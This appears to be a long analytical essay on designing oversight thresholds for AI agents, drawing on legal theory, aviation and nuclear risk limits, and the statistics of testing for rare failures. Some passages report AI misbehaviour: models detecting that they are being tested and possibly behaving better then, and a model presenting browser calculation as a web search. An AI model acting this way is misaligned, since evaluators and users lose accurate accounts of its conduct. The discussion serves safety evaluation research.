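The people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release may also be the people who lose money if it is late. A threshold set months earlier leaves less to their judgement on the day of release. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "if-then" triggers for uncertain situations, so that if certain capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse appear, tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension follows automatically. A shared threshold also helps competitors coordinate. A company will accept an expensive safeguard more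 readily if it can tell whether its rivals have adopted the same one, which is difficult if they have all promised only "appropriate" care.

The main difficulty for this argument comes from Kaplow's own point that how finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate question from when lawmakers fix its content. Tax codes are rules, but they are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax someone ought to pay. A published curve for sampling refunds is as much a rule as a $200 threshold, and the company can commit to it just as far in advance.

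Kolber considers the connection between the two questions superficial, but Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, replies that the same considerations decide both, with speed limits as an illustration. The safe speed depends on the driver, the car, the road, the weather and the reason for the journey. A fixed limit doesn't account for most of these and prohibits some harmless driving, but it may still prevent more accidents than a ban on "unjustified risks" because drivers and police can apply it. This is a good argument for fixing a number in advance, but it doesn't show that the penalty should jump at that number, since a fine can rise with every mile per hour over the limit.

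Segev also argues that smooth and discontinuous laws serve the same ultimate aims, such as preventing undeserved suffering, so choosing between them requires evidence about their effects. Such evidence is scarce for AI oversight. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which proposes graduated review of AI-written code in regulated industries, has no data from production use and relies on analytical estimates.

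Lines resist gradual weakening better than a published curve does. If the company checks 40% of its $200 refunds, a busy manager can propose 39%, and next month 38%, and no single cut will look like a breach. A rule that a person must approve every deletion has no slightly weaker version. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, connects this to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an outcome that holds because it stands out from the alternatives. In Schelling's example, giving an aggressor a few square miles of territory settles nothing, because both sides expect the retreat to continue until it reaches some boundary that looks like a natural place to stop.

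Many thresholds are not natural stopping places. A $200 limit can become $210 as easily as 40% can become 39%. Fennell retells a puzzle by Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff about ten law-firm associates who know how they rank and must vote on the standard for making partner. They first replace a standard that none of them meets with one that all of them meet. The top nine then vote to exclude the weakest, which raises the quality of the partnership. Next the top eight vote to exclude the ninth, supported by the associate already excluded, who would prefer to be left out alongside a stronger colleague. The standard rises one place at a time until they return to the original outcome, in which nobody makes partner, though none of them wanted that.

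The weaker associates could have stopped this by voting as a bloc, and they would have had more reason to do so if the standard could move only in large steps. This suggests that changes to an oversight threshold should be rare, large and visible, since a company that can rewrite its own threshold overnight has committed itself to very little.

### Cases that nobody can put in order

Oversight can rise smoothly with the stakes only if cases can be ranked by how much is at stake. Katz and Sandroni (2021) argue in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* that no such ranking exists for the hard cases in the middle, and that this is why courts treat a killing as either self-defence or not, with nothing in between.

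One of their examples comes from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park are a borderline crowd, and so are six people shouting outside a government building. If a seventh person joins the shouting, the small group becomes slightly more of a crowd. If the six had been exactly as much a crowd as the thousand, the seven would be more of one than the thousand, which seems wrong. So the two groups were not equal to begin with. Whether a group is a crowd depends on both its size and its density, and nothing determines exactly how much density makes up for smaller size.

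AI agents produce similar cases. Suppose one agent sends a mildly insulting email to 10,000 customers, and another sends one customer's medical records to a stranger. Many people would hesitate to say which mistake is worse. Revealing the customer's address too would clearly make the second mistake worse, but no easier to compare with the first.

Published schemes that use more than one criterion need a way to weigh them against each other. Kandikatla and Radeljić combine a model's influence on a decision with the consequences of that decision to assign one of four risk tiers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* would classify each use by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and reversibility of errors. Suppose task A scores 8 for harm and 3 for irreversibility, and task B scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, B scores higher, 12 to 11. If harm counts double, A scores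 higher, 19 to 16. Under a smooth schedule, the choice of weights would determine exactly how much more oversight one task gets than the other.

Splitting the difference can also be unprincipled. In *Bush v. Canfield*, a Connecticut case from 1818, a buyer had paid in advance for goods that the seller never delivered. In Katz and Sandroni's simplified figures, the buyer had paid $5,000 towards a price of $10,000, and the goods were worth only $7,000 by the delivery date. The buyer wanted the $5,000 back. The seller offered $2,000, which would have left the buyer as well off as if the goods had arrived. Each side had a sound principle, and the buyer won. The parties might well have settled at the midpoint of $3,500, but neither principle supports that figure.

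The argument is weaker within a single type of task. The company can rank refunds by size and increase oversight smoothly, without comparing refunds to solvents. It can also rank different tasks by expected loss once someone has put a price on each harm. People can dispute these prices, but companies and courts set them all the time. Fennell agrees that several criteria are often hard to combine, but cites work by Eric Kades suggesting that the various measures of how charitable an organisation is could form one workable scale.

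A system with five tiers also needs a ranking, since someone has to decide that tier 4 is worse than tier 3, so the part of Katz and Sandroni's argument that survives favours very few categories. They imagine a committee that interviews a hundred candidates for about six jobs. Its members all want the same three people and reject the same ninety, but they disagree about the remaining seven. No ranking of the seven is clearly right, so the committee will be tempted to hire either three people or ten. An oversight team could do the equivalent of hiring ten by requiring approval for every action that at least one reasonable weighting puts near the top. The team would not have to choose the weights, but it would have to check more actions. Katz and Sandroni admit that the choice between three and ten is itself rather ad hoc.

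### How large a category should be

Anyone who creates categories has to decide how much each one covers. Fennell compares some categories to blenders because they hide the differences between the things they group together. A grade of B hides the difference between the best and worst students who received it, and a "medium-risk" label does the same to AI agents. As a result, the safest agent in the tier gets more oversight than it needs, and the most dangerous gets too little.

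The obvious remedy is to divide the tier. According to Kaplow, finer distinctions are worth making when the cases differ widely in the harm they cause and it is easy to tell which case applies. Complicated rules can work even if most people never learn them. Few drivers know which roads are closed to hazardous cargo, but the few who carry it every week have good reason to learn. A company could likewise write detailed rules for laboratory orders without requiring everyone who handles refunds to read them.

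Finer tiers also create more boundaries to dispute, and *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* lists ambiguity at the edges of its categories among its limitations. Fennell's alternative is to make categories larger so that each combines benefits with burdens. For example, some airline passengers pass off pets as assistance animals to avoid a fee. One proposal would require anyone who flies with an assistance animal once to bring it on every later flight, including business trips. Fennell notes that this would be unfair to people whose need for assistance varies. Similarly, a company could give agents in the stricter oversight tier access to more tools. A team would then have less reason to describe its agent as harmless, because avoiding the extra checks would also mean losing those tools.

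### What each argument supports

| Argument | What it supports | Where the line belongs | What weakens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | A jump in the amount of oversight | Where review first repays its set-up cost | Many tasks sharing one set-up |
| Hazards that jump | A jump in the amount, on a capability trigger | At the low end of where the danger might begin | Abilities that improve gradually |
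| Indivisible safeguards | A jump in the kind of oversight | Where the whole safeguard first pays for itself | A way to buy part of it |
| Rules and commitment | A line for administration | Where people can recognise it and can't easily move it | A curve that outsiders can verify |
| Unrankable cases | A line for administration | Around every case that some reasonable weighting puts near the top | Agreement on the weights |

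Katz and Sandroni would reject the label in the last row, because they believe there are moral reasons, and not just practical ones for courts, against treating such cases by degree. But their argument shows only that a disputed case needs a decision, not that the right amount of oversight is much greater on one side of the line than on the other.

The reason for a threshold affects how far oversight should jump. A set-up cost or an indivisible safeguard determines both where the jump occurs and how large it is, such as 4.2 hours or one complete audit. A line drawn for ease of administration doesn't determine the size, and Kolber's point about misplaced lines is a reason to keep the jump small. If the company draws a line at $200 only because staff can remember the number, refunds above it might get a second look. Stopping all work until a manager signs would need one of the other arguments.

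## Giving extra weight to rare catastrophes

The mistaken refund and the laboratory accident both had an expected loss of 50 cents, so under the cost model they would get equal review. Safety engineers usually start by setting a maximum acceptable rate for failures of each severity, with lower rates for worse failures. They then require whatever design and checking it takes to stay within those rates. Whether this gives catastrophes extra weight depends on how fast the permitted rate falls as severity rises.

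### Permitted failure rates

The US Federal Aviation Administration sorts failures of an airliner's systems by their worst effects. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the following limits.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
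| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

More severe failures also require deeper checks. A minor failure needs only an appraisal of the design and installation. For a major one, the manufacturer may be able to rely on engineering judgement and the record of similar systems. Hazardous and catastrophic failures need a very thorough assessment, which for complex systems includes calculated probabilities.

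The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours. Adding up the chances of every possible catastrophic failure proved impractical, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred kinds and limited each to one per billion flight-hours. An aircraft with a thousand kinds, each just within that limit, would have almost ten times the accident rate they wanted. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

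The table may not give disasters extra weight, though it seems to. If a catastrophic failure kills a hundred times as many people as a hazardous one, making it a hundred times rarer gives both the same expected deaths per flight-hour. Within the top tier, the same limit applies to a crash that kills 400 people and an accident that kills two.

The extra weight comes from a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions. The FAA also limits how far a design can depend on the absence of a fault that nobody would notice. In its worked example, one pair of faults has a combined probability of one in a billion but still breaks the rules, because the hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present and the limit is 1 in 1,000.

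Factories and railways use a similar scale. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns and automatic train stops, has four "safety integrity levels". According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a level 1 system may fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

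Suppose a chemical reactor would overheat once in ten years, and its operator will accept an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, so it must meet level 3. If the operator will accept an explosion only once in 200,000 years, the system must meet level 4.

These tiers follow a smooth logarithmic rule, with the results rounded to whole numbers. For example, the base-10 logarithm of 2,000 is about 3.3, and dropping the fraction gives level 3. In the review model, each tenfold cut in the remaining risk takes 4.6 hours, so tenfold bands correspond to equal steps of 4.6 hours and the FAA's hundredfold bands to steps of 9.2 hours. The FAA's limits are also flexible, since it may accept a calculated rate two or three times above them. Aviation and IEC 61508 are therefore weak precedents for sharp jumps in oversight.

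The rules on backups are a better precedent, because a partial backup is useless. Under IEC 61508, if 60% to 90% of a complex component's failures are harmless or caught by its self-tests, the component can claim only level 1 by itself, level 2 if the design can survive one fault, and level 3 if it can survive two. Even if that share is above 99%, the component needs a backup to claim level 4.

### Frequency against number of deaths

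Engineers avoid tiers altogether by drawing a limit on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both scales are logarithmic, and the limit is usually a falling straight line. Its slope determines how much weight large accidents get. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so the expected deaths stay the same. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

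Griesmeyer and Okrent recount in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* that such lines entered reactor safety in 1967, when F. R. Farmer of Britain proposed one that measured an accident's severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released. Its slope was −1.5, so a tenfold larger release had to be about 32 times rarer. Later British papers, including one that Farmer co-wrote, gave the line a slope of −1. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that kept to Farmer's line, and suggested that this risk would be negligible. But a limit on iodine does not account for how many people live nearby.

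The Dutch limit for nuclear accidents has a slope of −2. Koessler and colleagues give it as 10⁻⁵/N² a year for an accident that kills 10 × N people. (They describe the fall in permitted frequency as exponential, but it is proportional to the inverse square of the number of deaths.) The limit allows an accident that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 once in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 once in a billion. The permitted expected deaths therefore drop from one in 10,000 years for the smallest of these accidents to one in a million years for the largest.

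British regulators are far more permissive than the Swiss about the transport of dangerous substances. They consider a yearly chance of 1,000 deaths unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 and acceptable at 1 in a million. The Swiss figures for tunnels and fixed installations are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a national transport network is much larger than a single tunnel.

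British safety law also requires whoever creates a risk between an upper and a lower limit to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This makes the response gradual between the two limits, although critics complain that the wording is vague.

With a slope of −1, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people add as many expected deaths to the permitted total as accidents that kill 10 to 100, and so does each further tenfold band. The total keeps growing as larger accidents are included, so the later British papers had to cap the size of the release they considered. With a slope of −1.5, each band adds only about 32% as much as the one before, and the total never exceeds about one and a half times the first band. A regulator who wants to limit total deaths without naming the worst possible accident therefore needs a line steeper than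 −1, even if every life counts the same.

### How many hours the weight adds

Suppose one of the company's tasks has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss. Both have an expected loss of $10,000, and with k = 0.5 and c = $100, each gets 7.8 hours of review.

To weight the larger loss more heavily, replace the expected loss with

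V* = p × R × (x/R)ᵃ

where p is the probability, x is the size of the loss and R is a reference loss, here $100,000, that keeps the answer in dollars. This is the sum W from the first section, rescaled. A limit line with a slope of −a holds V* constant, so each of the lines above corresponds to a value of a. The first task keeps its $10,000 whatever the exponent, and the second changes as follows.

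| Exponent a | Line with the same weight | Weighted loss, V* | Best review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Later British papers | $10,000 | 7.8 hours |
| 1.5 | Farmer's line | $1 million | 17.0 hours |
| 2 | Dutch nuclear limit | $100 million | 26.2 hours |

Farmer's exponent makes the rare loss count a hundred times as much but only roughly doubles the hours. The choice of the reference loss, R, has even less effect. Setting it at $1 million would take 2.3 hours off each task and leave the gap between them unchanged.

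The benefit of the extra 9.2 hours also seems implausibly large. In the model, the first 7.8 hours cut the chance of a billion-dollar loss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5 million, and the extra 9.2 cut it to 1 in 500 million. It is hard to believe that another day of reading could do this, or that anyone could confirm it. If the reviewer can't see the errors behind 5% of the risk, the chance never falls below 1 in 2 million, however long the review lasts.

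The weight makes more difference to which kind of safeguard the company should choose. It raises V from $10,000 to $1 million, which is above the $800,000 at which the outside audit from the last section becomes worth buying. The company might do even better to make the billion-dollar loss impossible, for example by never giving the agent access to the system where it could happen.

US nuclear rules have a similar structure. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, operators must show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. A plant that only just meets the first limit can meet the second if, once the core is damaged, its other barriers prevent a large release in 99 cases out of 100.

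### Reasons to count catastrophes for more

Expected loss is a sensible guide for handling 10,000 refunds because the good and bad outcomes average out, and the company can correct its methods as it goes. But a loss that destroys the company or, worse, kills thousands of people can't be undone or averaged out. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more consequential and less reversible harms, and so a larger one for deaths than for injuries.

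The company itself has an incentive to give rare catastrophes less than their full weight, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If it is worth $50 million, its expected loss from the rare task is only $500, and it would buy 1.8 hours of review instead of 7.8. This is a reason to count everyone's losses in full, but not to count them a hundred times over.

Another reason to give large losses extra weight is that losses may be heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large losses account for most of the average. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than x falls in proportion to 1/x¹·¹. The costliest 1% of incidents then account for about two-thirds of the expected loss. A company with records of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of having seen none of that 1%, and its average will usually be too low. Extra weight on large losses can correct for this, but someone who knew the true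 distribution wouldn't need the correction.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows that the expected harm from a catastrophe can be infinite, a result Weitzman named the "dismal theorem". People have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and allowing for errors in that estimate turns a bell curve, whose tail vanishes quickly, into a curve with a heavy tail. Weitzman also assumes that each further loss of income hurts more than the last, without limit, as society approaches having nothing. In the tail, the harm then grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the calculation sets no limit on what society should give up today to reduce the expected harm. Getting a finite answer requires a cap on the worst loss, and the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

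William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, objected that under these assumptions society would pay any price to avoid even a tiny chance of ending up with nothing. No society behaves this way. The theorem is more useful as evidence that expected-loss calculations can fail than as a guide to how much to spend.

The cap on the worst loss matters much less for ordinary review than for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to buy the audit or allow the task at all. Review hours grow with the logarithm of the loss, so raising the worst loss a thousandfold adds at most about 14 hours at an exponent of 1.

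### Reasons not to

Weighting makes the value of a life depend on how many other people die at the same time. With an exponent of 2, a death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts a thousand times as much as a death that happens alone. A regulator who followed this strictly would rather remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of that accident, which saves one life on average, than save 500 people who would otherwise die one by one.

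Real criteria have come close to this. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe a 1977 British scheme for building safety from CIRIA, a construction research association. It made the permitted chance of collapse inversely proportional to the number of people at risk, which treats lives equally, and then multiplied it by a "social criterion factor" of 0.05 for homes and offices but 0.005 for dams and places of assembly. The scheme thus allowed a theatre a tenth of the expected deaths it allowed an office block. CIRIA was trying to restrain an aversion to large accidents that had already led to disproportionate spending on them.

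Money and attention spent on preventing rare catastrophes can't be used elsewhere. In the worked example, the extra 9.2 hours of review cost $921 and reduce the ordinary expected loss by $198. If reviewers are scarce, spending about the same time on three $1,000 tasks that would otherwise go unchecked saves $2,400. A *Book Review* of *Safe Enough?*, a history of nuclear power, quotes Okrent, a former member of the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." Griesmeyer and Okrent add that costly safety rules for one source of electricity can push a country towards a more harmful one.

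Weighting severity heavily can also lead to paralysis. With an exponent of 1.5, a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a 1-in-100-million chance of losing $100 billion. Somebody can always imagine a larger disaster, and the decision then depends on probabilities too small for anyone to tell apart. Refusing to act also carries a risk of rare catastrophe, because an agent that the company has switched off can't catch a security hole that a tired employee misses.

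One defence is to ignore risks below some minimum. In 1977 Okrent and his colleague Chris Whipple suggested a level of risk below which a facility would need no review. But such a minimum could exclude the catastrophes that the weighting was meant to address.

Griesmeyer and Okrent also describe a British proposal by Bowen that gives catastrophes no extra weight. Bowen opposed a lower permitted frequency for major disasters because operators would struggle to achieve it and struggle even more to prove they had. The proposal kept the ordinary limit but required much greater confidence that a plant met it if a disaster was possible there. Bowen argued that after a large accident, it would be hard to tell bad luck from an analysis that had badly underestimated the risk.

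Bowen's approach seems better for AI agents. Most of the good reasons for extra weight concern harms that the estimate omits or probabilities that it gets wrong, and requiring greater confidence addresses those problems directly. Using a steep slope also assumes that lives matter more when people lose them together, a view that needs a separate defence.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Several groups have proposed limits of this kind for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds guide their choice of capability thresholds, and explain how a company might set the risk thresholds. A limit on expected deaths or dollar losses would apply equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the company could compare the two and divide its safety effort consistently. Capability thresholds set separately for each area may allow far more risk in one than in the other.

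Regulators have to specify which risks a limit covers. US regulators once allowed a rocket launch to carry a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. A limit for AI would similarly have to be divided among companies. To use invented numbers, suppose society would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a disaster of some size. If ten companies each have ten ways of causing it, an equal split would allow each way a chance of 1 in a million. Like the Concorde calculation, this works only if the count is right.

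Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually measure the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring that increase is less clear. If each company assumes that its competitors will soon release something equally dangerous, each can conclude that its own model adds almost no risk.

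A company that must stay below a limit also has a reason to underestimate its risk. One remedy is to split the estimate among assessors who can't see the total. For example, each could judge how much a model helps with a single stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release. Because the numbers are so uncertain, Koessler and colleagues would let a breach of the limit inform the decision but not determine it. A breach might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outsiders present.

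Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose a common set of tiers based on both likelihood and severity. In their illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. A company would classify its model repeatedly, from before training until after release, and would not deploy it if no safeguard could bring the risk down to an acceptable tier.

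Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising area for estimating risk numerically. Attackers will probably use AI to exploit weak systems before they can break into strong ones, and many countries and companies already record such incidents, so small harms should give warning of larger ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate. For risks like this, they suggest tiers based on scenarios, where the top tier is the full scenario and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. Extra weight would matter most for these risks, but nobody has reliable numbers to apply it to.

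Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they stay within that limit. At the time of the study, AI relied mainly on companies' voluntary commitments.

A regulator could also limit how much credit a company gets for its safeguards. Under a 1978 proposal for Canadian reactors, an operator could not claim that the special safety systems would fail less than once in 1,000 times, whatever its calculations showed. The limit was meant partly to allow for uncertainty and partly to make operators prevent accidents as well as contain them. Under the same rule, an AI company could not claim a one-in-a-billion risk by multiplying a few optimistic guesses.

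## What testing can show about rare failures

A tail-weighted schedule depends on very small probabilities, and the rarer a catastrophe is, the more evidence it takes to show that oversight has dealt with it. With the exponent from Farmer's line, the company in the review model cut the chance of a billion-dollar loss to 1 in 500 million. To confirm that figure by testing, the company would have to run the task about 1.5 billion times without such a loss.

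### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a failure rate would make a clean run less than 5% likely, statisticians say that a clean run rules that rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate still possible is the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

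p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean refunds, the company can claim a failure rate below about 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or 82 years of laboratory orders at 100 a day. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 342,000 years. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

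A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, as *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out. Zero failures in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

The amount of testing needed depends far more on how rare a failure is than on how severe it is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur considers a regulator who thinks it equally likely that a model's rate of harmful answers is *p* or half of *p*. If releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the regulator needs 915 harmless answers to justify release when *p* is 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. Raising the ratio of harms from 100 to 10,000 only doubles these numbers.

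### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with flight computers. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

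Fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is more practical for a system that makes few decisions. If it handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 16 months. Even an AI agent that places only a few orders a day would be hard to test this quickly, because each test has to be realistic and someone has to judge whether the result was right.

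Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking how much confidence a clean record justifies. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The developer's record helps little more. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight safe models in a row give the ninth a 90% chance of being safe, and only if it resembles the other eight.

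The targets are reasonable, since even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini object that a program could meet the target, but nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time.

Aviation and nuclear power have responded differently. The certification standard for airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available estimates. The standard called for developers to follow good practice and document their work, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance passengers need. British nuclear guidelines do not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, so the plant must have other, separate protection.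 About 30,000 trials without a failure could support a claim that the software fails no more often than that.

Littlewood and Strigini also recommend designs that are easier to check because they are simple, differ little from a proven predecessor, and keep the safety functions separate from everything else. For example, a small program that blocks payments above $500 is much easier to verify than the agent that requests them.

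### Why layers of oversight don't multiply

The company could stack checks to reach very low failure rates, but this works less well when checkers miss errors for the same reason. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading log that both read. Both then miss 2% of errors because of the shared cause. Each also misses 8% for separate reasons, and those misses coincide for 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of errors. In total, both miss about 2.6% of errors.

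| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.00% |

After the second checker, more checkers of the same kind add almost nothing. Removing the shared cause, for instance by giving one checker a separate source of records, would help more than hiring four more people.

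Programs written by people working separately often fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that several versions failed on the same input much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. One explanation, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so a mistake by one programmer is a sign that the next may make one too. Separate versions still improved reliability, but by much less than one would expect from multiplying their failure rates.

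It is also hard to confirm that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who concluded that they were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

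The company can measure the overlap between two checkers more easily if each misses 10% of errors. It can plant 1,000 known errors and count how many get past both. It should expect about 10 if the checkers are independent and 26 if a fifth of their misses are shared. This test measures the overlap only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### What is different about AI

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The test prompts may be closer to real attacks, but no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison. Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variants whose results are even slightly correlated,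 a set of 520 prompts provides only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The test sets contain few prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the two sets, the result puts an upper limit of about 1 in 174 on its rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer 1 time in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing the test.

Attackers look for inputs that work rather than picking them at random, and they can repeat the ones they find. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them. A low average failure rate across ordinary users therefore gives little protection from a persistent attacker.

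A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, testing it without a failure can show only that it rarely fails under test conditions, however many trials are run.

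### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have tried to get more from each test by measuring how close a model comes to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each of several hundred queries would produce a harmful output, including queries the model would almost always refuse. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these forecasts were for the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so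 it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful answers more common by altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe. They then sampled the altered model's answers and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

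Their results also show that testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Rewording mattered even more, with one paraphrase raising the estimated chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about 1 in a million to 19%. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models answering single questions.

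In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real use. They had the model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the figure for real ones. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

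Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. But for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer than that assumption in 8 cases. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

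Past conversations also can't reveal problems that come with new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long-running tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring access.

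### Safety cases

Where testing can't establish whether a system is safe, some industries require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Behrens and Özcan explain that British nuclear operators must submit one covering every potential hazard and update it after significant changes to the plant. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that carmakers, health services and high-rise builders have adopted the method, and that a growing body of work recommends it for frontier AI.

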